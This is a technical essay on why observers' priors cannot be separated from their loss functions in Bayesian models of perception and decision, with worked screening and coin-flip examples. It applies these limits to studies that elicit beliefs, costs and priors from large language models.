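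The fit to all 9,936 trials favoured a high exponent, such as 8, and a nearly flat prior, which matched the orientations shown in the experiment. Many earlier studies had assumed squared error. According to the formula, that assumption would have made a flat prior look as if it disfavoured horizontal and vertical orientations. If J were four times higher at those orientations than at the diagonals, the inferred prior would be eight times lower there.

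*People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, a conference abstract on visually guided movements, reports that using several levels of perceptual uncertainty can also separate prior beliefs from the cost of effort.

In some experiments, subjects judge which of two stimuli is larger instead of giving an estimate. Hahn and colleagues find that three noise levels are enough for such comparisons if both stimuli are noisy, and two if the noise in one is negligible. Preliminary simulations suggest that comparisons need more trials than estimates do.

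### When more noise levels do not help

Hahn and colleagues show that the exceptional set includes one of the most common models of how people judge magnitudes. This model assumes Weber's law, under which noise grows in proportion to the magnitude, and a lognormal prior, under which the magnitude's logarithm is normally distributed.

A short calculation shows why adding noise levels fails here. Let m be the reading of the log length, with noise σ. Let the prior have a median of M pixels and a standard deviation of τ on the log scale, and let w = τ²/(τ² + σ²). The answer a that minimises an L_p loss in pixels is

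log a = w·m + (1 − w)·[log M + (p − 1)·τ²/2]

with p = −1 for MAP. The exponent and the prior median appear only inside the square brackets, where a change in one can exactly offset a change in the other. Adding noise changes w, but the contents of the brackets stay the same.

Suppose τ is 0.3 and three observers have different loss functions and prior medians. The first uses squared error with a prior median of 100 pixels, the second uses the MAP estimate with a median of 114, and the third uses p = 8 with a median of 76. If the reading corresponds to 140 pixels, all three answer 132 when σ is 0.15 and 121 when σ is 0.3, and they would agree at any other noise level too. The earlier example, with a flat prior and noise at 5 per cent of the length, has the same problem, so blurring the images further would not have shown which row of the table was right.

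Straub and colleagues found that two noise levels separate a low prior mean from an effort cost on a logarithmic scale. This works because their effort cost shrinks every response by the same factor, however noisy the readings are. But the effect of the exponent grows with the noise at exactly the same rate as the pull of the prior, so two noise levels cannot separate them. Straub and colleagues did not face this problem because they kept the loss at squared error plus an effort cost.

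Remington and colleagues asked people to reproduce time intervals at a single noise level. Hahn and colleagues analyzed these data and found, as expected, that different loss-function exponents, each with its own fitted prior, gave virtually identical likelihoods. The ambiguity remained when they simulated the same kind of observer at four noise levels.

One proposed way to identify the loss function is to change the distribution of stimuli until the observer adopts a different prior. In a simulation, the new prior had two peaks, while the encoding and the loss function stayed the same. Changing the loss function's exponent then no longer had the same effect as moving the prior's median. Data from four noise levels identified the loss function correctly, but data from one noise level still did not. The method should also work if the encoding adapts along with the prior, but a simultaneous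 change in the loss function would undermine it.

Hahn and colleagues prove that exceptional models have zero volume among all models, so a model drawn at random will almost certainly be identifiable. However, they draw the prior and the encoding independently, and in real systems the two may be related. Under the efficient coding hypothesis, √J is proportional to how often each stimulus occurs, so common stimuli are encoded more precisely. An observer with Weber's-law noise and a prior proportional to 1/s satisfies this hypothesis, and by the same algebra it is also exceptional, at least away from the ends of its range. Models close to the exceptional set are also a problem in practice, because separating their priors from their loss functions may take an enormous number of trials.

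### Interval timing and speed perception

Acerbi and colleagues found a similar problem in 2014 using simulations of interval timing. They used a family of loss functions with an adjustable width, where a very narrow loss led to the MAP estimate and a wide one was close to squared error. The data only weakly determined this width, so they advised caution about claims that people use a particular loss function when judging time.

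They also simulated an experiment whose feedback encouraged a narrower loss. This made the recovered prior considerably worse, even though the experimenter would have more control over the observer's goal. However, the fitted model still had to estimate the loss's width, so the simulation doesn't show that narrow losses are harmful when the researcher can fix them at their true values.

In the speed-perception simulation, where the prior was easier to recover, the method still worked when the observer's assumed noise could differ from its actual noise. That experiment had two contrast levels, one with twice the sensory noise of the other, while the timing experiment had two ranges of intervals but only one level of sensory noise. This fits the later theorem, but the two simulations also used different priors and sensory scales, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of having two noise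 levels.

Acerbi and colleagues apply the loss on the observer's internal scale, which was logarithmic for time intervals, while Hahn and colleagues apply it in the units of the stimulus. For an observer with a lognormal posterior, squared error on the log scale gives the same estimate as absolute error in pixels. A researcher who says a network minimises squared error therefore needs to specify the scale.

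### Switching between equivalent pairs

Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) used the ambiguity in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*. Their metamers are different pairs of a prior and a cost function that have the same optimal responses. They examined how people reacted when the experiment switched from one pair to another.

For example, in the original blurred-line task, where the noise is constant, two different pairs of prior and loss function give the same best answer for every reading. In the first pair, the prior mean is 100 pixels and the loss function penalizes underestimation three times as heavily as overestimation. As before, a reading of 140 pixels then gives a posterior mean of 132 but a best answer of 138. In the second pair, the prior mean is 130 pixels and the loss function penalizes both kinds of error equally. For the same reading, the posterior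 mean and the best answer are then both 138.

Two learners have mastered the first pair when the experiment switches to the second. One has learned by trial and error which answer suits each reading, without modelling the lengths or the costs separately. Its answers are still the best available, so it has no reason to change them. The other has learned a prior and a cost function and must update both. Its answer will rise to 144 if it learns the new prior first, or fall to 132 if it learns the new costs first, before returning to 138.

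A temporary shift like this is evidence that the learner represents the prior and the costs separately. If there is no shift, the result is harder to interpret, because a learner who updated both at the same rate might also stay close to 138 throughout.

Sohn and Jazayeri applied the method to two tasks that researchers had traditionally explained with Bayesian models. People's responses supported the Bayesian account when they reproduced time intervals, but not when they had to adjust their movements to a visual rotation. Researchers therefore could not tell from the models' earlier success which task involved separate knowledge of priors and costs.

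Xue and Rahnev draw a similar distinction in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*. They consider the general claim that cognition is Bayesian difficult to falsify, and suggest testing whether cognition explicitly uses Bayes' rule at the algorithmic level. "Metamer" has another use in neuroscience, where Lengyel (2025) proposes finding different stimuli that produce the same posterior under a given model, then checking whether they evoke the same neural responses. One could run the same check on a network's activations, but it would test the model's account of the posterior, not its loss function.

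A language model with fixed weights can learn between trials only through its prompt. A researcher could put past line lengths and the penalties for errors in the prompt and vary them separately. In the example, a network that used both correctly would answer 138 under either matched pair, whether both were old or both were new. It would answer 144 with the new lengths and the old penalties, and 132 with the old lengths and the new penalties. The mixed prompts are a stricter test than the matched ones, because a network that ignored all this information could also give the same answer to both matched pairs.

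### Which network experiments the theory covers

The theorems apply to continuous estimates of a single quantity, such as a length, an orientation or a duration. They could therefore apply to networks that estimate magnitudes from images, as some did in BayesBench. Networks have the advantage that a researcher can generate many images at several blur levels and measure J directly. But the response noise must still be symmetric, and it might not be if a language model favours round numbers.

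Hahn and colleagues distinguish sensory noise from noise in the stimulus itself, which an experimenter could add by showing many lines of different lengths and asking for their average length. They find that varying stimulus noise also makes most models identifiable, provided that J isn't constant, but in their simulations this was generally less effective than varying sensory noise. If a prompt states a length exactly, there may be no sensory noise to vary. Noisy measurements in the prompt would be closer to stimulus noise.

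Some observer models fitted to language models will probably fall into the exceptional set, although this is an inference from the mathematics that Hahn and colleagues did not test. Researchers often borrow the logarithmic scale and lognormal prior from studies of human magnitude judgements. If they fit that model to a language model's estimates without knowing the loss function's exponent, blurring the images will not show whether the network has a low prior or a loss function with a low exponent. They could instead fill the prompt with earlier examples clustered around two lengths, but they would have to check that the network had adopted a prior with two peaks.

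A real network's noise may not follow Weber's law, in which case the network could lie outside the exceptional set. The logarithmic model would then be wrong, and a fit based on it still could not separate the prior from the exponent.

The theorems also assume that the outputs come from a Bayesian observer whose noise model matches the actual noise in its readings. As the earlier Gaussian example showed, an observer that misjudges its own noise can imitate one with a different prior, even at two noise levels. Hahn and colleagues recommend checking whether data simulated from the fitted model reproduce the observed biases and variability. This check can expose a poor fit, but an equivalent observer would also pass it. Their L_p family also excludes asymmetric losses, such as the one in the metamer example.

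Hahn and colleagues exclude models in which the hidden state is discrete or has many dimensions. Many questions put to language models involve such states, including which disease a patient has, which flight a user would prefer and whether a statement is true. For those questions, two noise levels carry no comparable guarantee. The loss may also depend on which state is true, not just on the size of the error, and this brings back the exact trade-off between prior and loss that the L_p family excludes.

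## Why choices alone do not separate beliefs from utilities

A screening decision involves only two states, disease and no disease, and the loss from a mistake depends on which one is true. A researcher can therefore exactly offset a change in the prior by changing the losses, as in the earlier example of doubling the prior on long lines and halving their losses. Testing a network on more patients will not show which combination of prior and losses it uses.

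### Why the trade-off is exact

Take an observer with prior q(s), noise model q(x | s) and loss function L(a, s). Given evidence x, it picks the action a with the smallest value of

E(a, x) = Σₛ L(a, s) · q(x | s) · q(s)

This is the expected loss multiplied by the total probability of x, which is the same for every action and so can't affect the choice.

Now pick any positive number c(s) for each state and build a second observer with the same noise model but a different prior and loss function:

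q′(s) = c(s) · q(s) / Z, where Z = Σₛ c(s) · q(s)

L′(a, s) = L(a, s) / c(s)

In the second observer's sum, the c(s) in the prior cancels the c(s) in the loss, which leaves

E′(a, x) = E(a, x) / Z

Dividing every action's total by the same positive number doesn't change which total is smallest, and it preserves ties. The result holds for every x, because c depends on the state and not on the evidence. A utility is a loss with the sign reversed, so the same proof applies.

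### A screening example

Suppose a network reads patients' test results and either flags each patient for treatment or clears them. The first observer model of this network has a prior probability of 0.2 that a patient has the disease. It assigns a loss of 4 to a missed case, 1 to a false alarm, and 0 to a correct decision. Without test results, the expected loss is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for clearing the patient and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for flagging them, so the observer is indifferent.

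Setting c to 4 for disease and 1 for no disease gives the second observer. Its prior is 0.5 and both errors have a loss of 1, so it is also indifferent.

The likelihood ratio Λ is how many times more probable the test results are if the patient has the disease than if not. Multiplying the prior odds by Λ gives the posterior odds. The first observer starts at odds of 1 to 4 and flags a patient when its credence exceeds its decision threshold of 0.2. The second starts at even odds and has a threshold of 0.5.

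| Likelihood ratio Λ | First observer's credence (threshold 0.2) | Second observer's credence (threshold 0.5) | Decision of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.33 | Clear |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Indifferent |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Flag |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.86 | Flag |

When Λ is 2, both observers flag the patient, the first as a precaution although it thinks the disease unlikely, and the second because it thinks the disease likely. A third observer with a prior of 0.01, whose loss for a missed case is 99 times its loss for a false alarm, would make the same decisions.

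Changing the stakes doesn't necessarily separate the two observers. If a new prompt doubles the cost of a missed case for both, both will start flagging patients at Λ = 0.5. The same happens if the prompt doubles both observers' prior odds. To separate them, the experimenter has to fix one of these quantities in absolute terms. For example, if the prompt states that 30 per cent of patients have the disease, and both observers adopt that figure and have no test results, the first will flag everyone and the second will clear everyone.

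### Random choices help only if the randomness has a known form

Real networks don't always choose the same action in similar cases, and the frequencies of their choices contain extra information. A common decision rule for such data is the softmax, under which the probability of an action falls exponentially with its expected loss:

P(a | x) ∝ exp(−expected loss of a given x / T)

T is a noise scale. When T is close to zero, the observer nearly always takes the best action, and when T is very large, the observer chooses almost at random.

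The softmax depends on the sizes of the expected losses as well as their order, and rescaling changes the sizes. The second observer's expected losses are half the first observer's for a patient with Λ = 2, and smaller by a factor of 2.8 for a patient with Λ = 6. With T = 1, the first observer flags these two patients with probabilities of 66 and 88 per cent, and the second with probabilities of 58 and 67 per cent. Halving the second observer's T raises its probabilities to 66 and 81 per cent, which matches the first observer's probability for the first patient but not for the second. With enough choices, a researcher who knows that the network follows a softmax with a constant T can therefore tell the two observers apart.

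But suppose the noise affects log-odds instead of expected losses, so that

P(flag | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · [log posterior odds − log threshold odds]))

The quantity in square brackets is log Λ for both observers. If k is 1, both flag the two patients with probabilities of 67 and 86 per cent, and their probabilities also match for every other patient and every other k. Alternatively, the second observer could reproduce the first observer's softmax choices exactly by following a softmax whose T varies with the evidence. Researchers can use the choices to separate prior from loss only if they have an independent reason to assume a particular form of randomness.

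A language model uses a softmax to turn its internal scores into probabilities for the next token. Those scores need not be expected losses, so the softmax alone doesn't justify inferring expected losses from the probabilities.

### The same problem in decision theory

Wald's complete class theorem pairs every admissible policy with a prior, and its proof shows why that prior depends on the loss function. Each screening policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its average loss among patients with the disease and its average loss among healthy patients. Random mixtures of policies fill the gaps between these points, forming a convex region. An admissible policy lies on the region's lower-left edge. A straight line can touch the region at that point without cutting through it, and the line's slope gives the prior odds.

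The prior works as an exchange rate between losses in the two states. If we divide all losses among patients with the disease by 4, the axis is in new units and the prior odds implied by the slope become four times as large, but the policy stays the same. The theorem therefore gives a prior for each loss function we might assume, but no way to choose between them.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives both a utility function and a unique prior from preferences, but *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* explains that the prior is unique only under an added assumption. Savage considers options that lead to the same consequence in every state, such as receiving £100 whatever happens, and implicitly assumes that the consequence has the same utility in every state. The axioms don't imply this assumption, and no choice can test it. Without it, infinitely many priors are consistent with the same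 preferences. The assumption is especially awkward in screening, where a missed case can occur only if the patient has the disease, so its harm has no counterpart when the patient is healthy.

Even when the prizes are money, the probabilities inferred from an agent's choices depend on which prizes are assumed to have constant utility. *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) illustrates this with currencies. In a simplified version of its example, a dollar will be worth either 100 or 150 yen, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and an agent is indifferent between receiving a dollar if it is worth 100 yen and receiving a dollar if it is worth 150. If each dollar has the same utility in both cases, the agent must consider them equally probable. If each yen has the same utility in both cases, then 100 × p₁ = 150 × p₂, and the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The agent's choices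 don't show which currency has constant utility.

*A Weak System of Axioms for "Rational" Behavior and the Nonseparability of Utility from Prior* (Rubin, 1987) starts from axioms that are as weak as possible. These axioms still imply Bayesian behaviour, but they do not separate the utility function from the prior.

Some theories represent utilities entirely as prior beliefs. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (Friston and Ao, 2011) describes adaptive behaviour without a separate reward or cost function. It recasts optimal policies as prior expectations about the states an agent will pass through, so the agent seeks out valuable states because it expects to encounter them. A "prior" of this kind functions as a preference, and it would be a mistake to read it as the agent's credence about a patient.

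### Gambles with known probabilities

The classical remedy is to add choices with known probabilities. Suppose a prompt gives the exact probability p that a patient has the disease and provides no test results. If the network switches from clearing to flagging at p = 0.2, it treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. If it then switches at Λ = 1 for patients with test results and an unstated base rate, its prior odds times 4 must equal 1, so its prior is 0.2. If it had switched at p = 0.5 in the first task, the same switch at Λ = 1 would imply a prior of 0.5.

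This works only if the network adopts the stated probability and applies the same costs under both prompts. It doesn't require any particular relation between a missed case and the outcomes when the disease is absent, because the stated probability is that of the disease itself.

Anscombe and Aumann (1963) developed a theory that combines uncertain events with lotteries of known probability. For example, an agent might choose between winning a prize if the patient has the disease and winning the same prize if a wheel stops on red. If it is indifferent when the chance of red is 0.2, its credence in the disease appears to be 0.2. But the agent can win on the wheel whether or not the patient is ill, so this inference again needs Savage's assumption that the prize is worth the same in both cases. If the prize were worth more to the agent when the patient was ill, the same indifference would imply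 a lower credence.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) examines how much such lotteries help when the number of choices is limited. In Helzner's model, an agent has beliefs about which consequence each option will bring, a utility for each consequence, and a sensitivity α, the inverse of the softmax's noise scale. Utilities range from 0 for the worst consequence to 1 for the best. Each consequence has the same utility wherever it occurs, which rules out the exact rescaling.

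Different combinations of beliefs and utilities can still give an option the same expected utility. One of Helzner's tasks involves insurance claims, where neither, one or both of two investigators may agree that a claim warrants investigation. Suppose an agent gives these outcomes probabilities of 20, 40 and 40 per cent, and values agreement by only one investigator at 0.5. The claim's expected utility is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.6. An agent with probabilities of 20, 25 and 55 per cent that values that outcome at 0.2 also gets 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.55 = 0.6. The model uses one set of weights to calculate beliefs about all the options from their features, so a change in beliefs usually can't offset a change in utilities exactly for every option at once, but it can often come close enough to make the difference hard to detect.

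Helzner simulated choices with known parameters and tried to recover them. The 90 per cent interval for α, which measures how closely the agent follows expected utility, contained the true value in 45 of 50 simulated datasets, the expected rate. The intervals for beliefs and utilities were wide, and the errors in their estimates were correlated. The choices were therefore enough to estimate α, but they provided little information about the agent's beliefs and utilities. A standard calibration check didn't reveal this weakness, because an interval can have the right coverage and still be too wide to be informative.

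In principle, adding lotteries makes the utilities identifiable if the lotteries are varied enough. But across 100 simulated datasets, replacing 25 of 50 uncertain choices with lottery choices narrowed the interval for the utilities by only 0.8 per cent and didn't detectably reduce the error. Helzner hadn't designed the lotteries to be as informative as possible about utilities, and a researcher could give a network thousands of them, so the result shows only that lotteries may help little in small experiments.

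Helzner then applied the choice-only model to two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose among 30 insurance claims and among 30 gambles on urns, making about 300 choices at each of five sampling temperatures. The beliefs were not identifiable even with unlimited choices, because the belief part of the choice-only model had 64 free parameters for the insurance claims and 96 for the gambles, while 30 options provide at most 29 independent differences in expected utility. Helzner therefore compared only the estimates of α, and found support for an effect of temperature in two of the four combinations of language model and task. The other two were inconclusive.

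### Using a stated probability in place of the belief

Researchers can ask a language model for its probabilities, which decision theorists could not do with choice data alone. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. They tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout. For each case they asked for the probability of the condition, and separately for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then used a softmax to find the costs of false positives, false negatives and deferral that best explained the decisions, given the elicited probabilities. They report only cost ratios, because multiplying all the costs and the noise scale by the same number leaves the softmax's predictions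 unchanged.

The option to defer does not make the elicited probabilities unnecessary, at least when the observer always takes the best action. This is so even though the model assumes that deferral costs the same whether or not the patient is ill. With a deferral cost of 0.5, the first screening observer clears patients below Λ = 0.57, flags them above Λ = 4 and defers in between. An observer with a prior of 0.5 and the same deferral cost makes the same choices if a missed case costs 1.375 and a false alarm costs 2.5. Yet the first observer considers missed cases four times as bad as false alarms, while the second considers them little more than half as bad.

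Yamin and colleagues checked how often the models' decisions matched the best action under the fitted costs. They also asked the models which costs they would use, and repeated the decision task with each model's elicited probability in the prompt.

| Model | Match using the model's self-reported costs | Match using fitted costs | Match using fitted costs, with the elicited probability in the prompt |
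|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The fitted costs describe the decisions much better than the self-reported ones for three of the four, partly because Yamin and colleagues chose the fitted costs to match those decisions. In some conditions the models deferred on nearly every case, and many different sets of costs would explain such decisions equally well.

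Any error in the elicited probabilities also distorts the inferred losses. Suppose a network states a credence of 0.2 for a borderline patient but acts on 0.5, and that its stated odds are similarly distorted for every other patient. A researcher who takes the stated figures at face value will infer that the network's loss for a missed case is four times its loss for a false alarm, when the two are equal.

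Yamin and colleagues ran several checks on this step. Adding random noise that moved the probabilities by about 10 per cent on average changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5 per cent, and averaging five answers to the same question changed them by less than 2 per cent. Costs were also similar when the prompt used to elicit the probabilities specified a cost function. The first two checks address random errors, which largely cancel out, and the third addresses distortions that depend on the framing. None of them would detect a distortion that shifted every elicited probability in the same direction. Tests that assume no utility function can examine more directly whether decisions follow the stated probabilities.

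Stating a probability in the prompt doesn't isolate the effect of belief. Yamin and colleagues gave the models the correct probability for each case and predicted how much their decisions would improve if only their beliefs changed. The predictions correlated weakly and negatively with the actual improvements (−0.26). When the researchers also allowed the fitted losses to change, the correlation rose to 0.75. They conclude that stating a probability also changes the preferences behind the models' choices, so the models act as if deferral carried a greater loss.

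The rescaling proof suggests a second explanation. If the elicited probabilities weren't the credences that the models originally acted on, the original cost estimates would have reflected the difference. Supplying an explicit probability could remove that difference, and the fitted costs would change even if the models' preferences did not. The 0.75 also somewhat overstates predictive performance, because the researchers estimated the new costs from the same decisions whose results they were predicting.

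Researchers have tried to fix the loss function by stating the costs in the prompt. The fitted cost ratios usually moved towards the stated ones, but many stopped short or overshot. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 per cent of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in 25 per cent with minimal reasoning. Researchers therefore can't assume that a network has adopted the loss function stated in its prompt.

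### Utilities without uncertainty

If the outcome of every option is certain, credences about outcomes don't affect the choices, so the choices alone can reveal a ranking of utilities. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used this method on seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The models chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, or adopting one of two policies. For each model and type of outcome, they fitted a utility to every outcome. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent in every case.

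They then tested whether the same utilities affected how well the models worked. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt promised that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Panels of three other language models compared the two versions without seeing the promised outcomes. Across 8,400 comparisons, the version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, excluding ties, with a 95 per cent interval of 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit.

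The models produced better work when directly asked to make a strong effort. That work won 76.8 per cent of comparisons against work from the same prompt without the request, with a clear benefit in 25 of the 28 combinations. The promised outcomes also had some effect. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the models' work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against work produced with no sponsor, even excluding outright refusals.

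Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences between outcomes aren't evidence that those outcomes motivate a model. Yet the competition brings uncertainty back in. How much an outcome should motivate an expected-utility maximiser depends on

(how much extra effort raises the chance of winning) × (the chance that the sponsor pays) × (the utility of the outcome)

A model that strongly preferred one outcome would still have no reason to work harder for it if it assigned zero probability to the sponsor being real, or thought that effort wouldn't affect the judges. The experiment measured neither belief. Its result is a good reason not to predict a model's effort from its pairwise choices, but we can't tell from it whether the utilities had no influence on the writing or the models doubted the offer.

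## How the assumed decision rule can create a false prior

So far the observer has usually picked the best answer under its posterior, but it could also draw an answer at random from the posterior. After 3 heads in 10 flips, an observer with a flat prior over a coin's bias has a posterior that peaks at 0.3. It might answer 0.3 every time, or 0.25 once and 0.45 the next time. A researcher who assumes the wrong rule can infer a prior that the network doesn't have. Iterated learning, a method for measuring priors, is especially prone to this error because it assumes random draws.

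### Iterated learning

Iterated learning began as a model of how languages change when each generation learns from the one before. To measure an agent's prior over the bias of coins, the experimenter repeats three steps:

1. Show the agent the results of 10 flips.
2. Ask it to estimate the coin's probability of heads, h.
3. Simulate 10 new flips of a coin with that probability, and return to step 1.

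Suppose the agent draws each estimate from its posterior p(h | d), where d is the number of heads, and its noise model matches the simulated coin. If its estimates in one round follow its prior, then the next 10 flips show d heads with probability p(d), and the next estimate h′ has the distribution

Σ_d p(h′ | d) · p(d) = p(h′)

This is the prior again. The chain also approaches the prior from other starting points, as long as every estimate remains possible. Statisticians call the procedure Gibbs sampling. It can reveal a prior that is too weak to detect in single answers, because the prior's influence builds up over the rounds.

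In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied the method to GPT-4, running 100 chains of 12 rounds for each question. They started the coin chains from probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and in each round prompted GPT-4 to predict the number of heads in another 100 flips. Most of the estimated probabilities gradually moved close to 0 or 1. If these estimates reflect GPT-4's prior, that prior favours coins that land nearly always heads or nearly always tails. Experiments on people had produced a similar pattern.

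In another task, GPT-4 judged how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off, and Zhu and Griffiths checked the recovered prior against a fresh set of judgements. For proteins that switch the gene on, a Bayesian model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers using the recovered prior and 0.85 using a flat prior. The model predicted the posterior mean, which is sensible whether GPT-4 draws from its posterior or reports the mean, so the check doesn't test the assumption of random draws. Zhu and Griffiths ran no such check for coins, because the prior has little effect on any single estimate. They do say that the method's main limitation is its assumption that language models answer by drawing from a posterior.

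### A coin prior from an agent without one

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation of the coin result. Suppose the model just reports the proportion of heads it has seen. If it sees k heads in 10 flips, the next 10 flips come from a coin that lands heads with probability k/10. The number of heads then drifts at random until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays because the coin now always lands the same way.

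The starting point fixes the chance of each ending. The expected number of heads in the next round is 10 × k/10 = k, so the average over many chains never changes. Every chain eventually ends at 0 or 10, so a start of 3 heads requires

10 × P(all heads) = 3

and the chain ends at all heads with probability 0.3 and at all tails with probability 0.7. No prior enters the calculation.

Zhu and Griffiths used starting probabilities that average 0.5, so this rule would send half the chains to each end. About two-thirds of the chains would arrive within 12 rounds. They estimated that their coin chains had converged after one round, but the estimates in those chains kept spreading after that. For the protein task, they judged convergence with a Mann–Whitney test, which mainly detects shifts up or down. If they used the same test for coins, they would not have detected a distribution spreading symmetrically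 around 0.5.

A genuine Bayesian observer can produce the same false prior. The table compares three observers that all have a flat prior and see 10 flips per round.

| How the observer answers | Estimate after 3 heads in 10 | Estimates after many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from the posterior | Random, with mean 0.33 and standard deviation 0.13 | Flat, like the prior |
| Reports the posterior mean | 0.33 | Centred on 0.5, with standard deviation 0.22 |
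| Reports the posterior's peak | 0.30 | All at 0 or 1 |

A flat distribution has a standard deviation of 0.29. A researcher who assumed random draws would therefore conclude that the second observer expects roughly fair coins and that the third expects completely biased ones. The second observer's answers are optimal under squared error, and the third's are MAP estimates.

### Varying the starting value

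Cui and Yu propose a test. An agent that draws from its posterior should end with the same distribution of estimates from any reasonable start, while an agent that reports the observed proportion should not. They tested six models at a sampling temperature of 1, starting coin chains from different numbers of heads between 0 and 10.

GPT-4o mini looked deterministic because its final distribution depended on where the chains started. The share of chains ending at all heads rose with the starting number of heads, as the calculation predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B looked stochastic because each reached much the same distribution from every start. None of the three had the U-shaped pattern. The two Claude models' estimates clustered around 0.5, and Llama's were mostly low.

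The other two models show why the test can mislead. GPT-4o always ended at all heads, and Gemma 2 2B at all tails. Cui and Yu found that GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads, even after a run of tails. If it otherwise reports roughly the observed proportion, its chains can leave zero heads but not all heads, so a nearly deterministic rule eventually brings every chain to all heads, wherever it starts. Cui and Yu accept that avoiding zero may reflect some kind of prior, but they attribute the convergence on all heads to the procedure, not to a belief that coins always land heads.

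They also acknowledge that some deterministic rules lead to the same distribution from any start, but suggest that such convergence usually indicates a specific prior. The second observer in the table is such a case. It has a prior, but the chain gives the wrong one. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the recovered distribution is the agent's prior.

Failing the test is also inconclusive if the chains are short. Suppose an agent draws from its posterior but has an extreme prior, proportional to [h(1 − h)]^(−0.95), with nearly all its weight close to 0 and 1. Each round removes only about 1 per cent of the average effect of the starting value, so 89 per cent remains after 12 rounds. This agent would look much like one that reports the observed proportion.

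A more direct test with a language model would be to ask the same question many times. Given 3 heads in 10 flips, an agent that reports the proportion always answers 0.3, while the answers of the agent with the extreme prior have a standard deviation of about 0.14. A spread of that size could also come from another source of randomness, but without it the answers could not be draws from a posterior this wide.

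Cui and Yu also repeated the life-expectancy task from the 2024 study. The model hears a man's current age and predicts how long he will live, and the experimenter draws the next man's age at random between 1 and that prediction. All six models reached similar distributions from different starts, which Cui and Yu classify as stochastic behaviour. This result rules out the counterpart of reporting the observed proportion, which is to predict the lifespan that makes the man's current age most likely. The chance of meeting him at exactly that age is highest if he dies immediately, so the rule would predict his current age and drive the estimates down towards 1.

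A model that followed another deterministic rule, giving one fixed prediction for each age, could also reach the same distribution from every start. Its predictions would still vary because the ages are drawn at random.

The same problem arises in Zhu and Griffiths's extension of the method to forecasts of speculative events. They told GPT-4 the year in which human-level AI had arrived and asked when superhuman AI would follow, then drew the next year for human-level AI at random between 2024 and the answer. The chains settled on a median of 2042 for superhuman AI. But a model that had no prior over the date and always added nine years to the year it was given would produce a median of about 2041, whatever the starting year, and one that always added ten would produce about 2043. We can interpret 2042 as GPT-4's prior median only if we assume that GPT-4 drew from a posterior and that it treated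 the year of human-level AI as equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval.

*AutoElicit* (2024) instead specifies a type of predictive model in the prompt, such as a linear one, and estimates its coefficients from the language model's predictions. It uses these estimates to extract a prior and a posterior, and to check whether the language model predicts with the prior it gives when asked for one. This avoids the chain, but the coefficients are meaningful only if the language model predicts in the specified way. Large approximation errors can show that it doesn't.

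### The temperature trade-off

Some decision rules, such as the softmax from the screening example, fall between always choosing the best answer and drawing from the posterior. They favour better answers to different degrees. Softmax probabilities depend only on each action's utility divided by the noise scale T, so the utilities and T can't be estimated separately from choices. If a network often picks the worse of two options, their utilities may be close together or T may be large.

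The same trade-off affects beliefs. Suppose an observer raises its posterior to a power κ and draws its answer from the result:

P(answer h | d) ∝ p(h | d)^κ ∝ p(h)^κ · p(d | h)^κ

If κ is 1, the observer draws from its posterior. As κ grows, its answers approach the posterior's peak, and if κ is 0, it ignores the posterior. The right-hand side has the form of an ordinary posterior with a different prior and noise model. An observer that sharpens its posterior can therefore give the same answers as one that has a sharper prior, assumes less noise in the evidence, and draws from its posterior without sharpening.

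For example, suppose one observer gives a disease a prior of 0.2, has a test that is right 80 per cent of the time for both sick and healthy patients, and squares its posterior odds before drawing an answer. A second observer gives the disease a prior of 0.06, believes the test is right 94 per cent of the time, and draws directly from its posterior.

| Test result | First observer's credence | Second observer's credence | How often both answer "disease" |
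|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.06 | 6% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Negative | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.4% |

If the researcher assumes that the network draws from its posterior, the fit will return a prior of 0.06, even if the true one is 0.2.

In the blurred-line task, raising the posterior to the fourth power halves the standard deviations of both the prior (from 20 pixels to 10) and the assumed noise (from 10 pixels to 5). The prior's share of the estimate doesn't change. The researcher can tell the two observers apart by requiring the assumed noise to match the real scatter of the readings, but this doesn't work when a prompt states the evidence exactly, because then there is no scatter.

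A language model's sampling temperature has the same effect on single-token answers. If the model's token probabilities equal its posterior, a temperature of 0.5 squares them. The researcher can correct for this known power, but not for any sharpening the network has learned. Zhu and Griffiths used a temperature of 1 to match the assumption of posterior sampling. This setting leaves the token probabilities unchanged, but it doesn't show that they equal a posterior.

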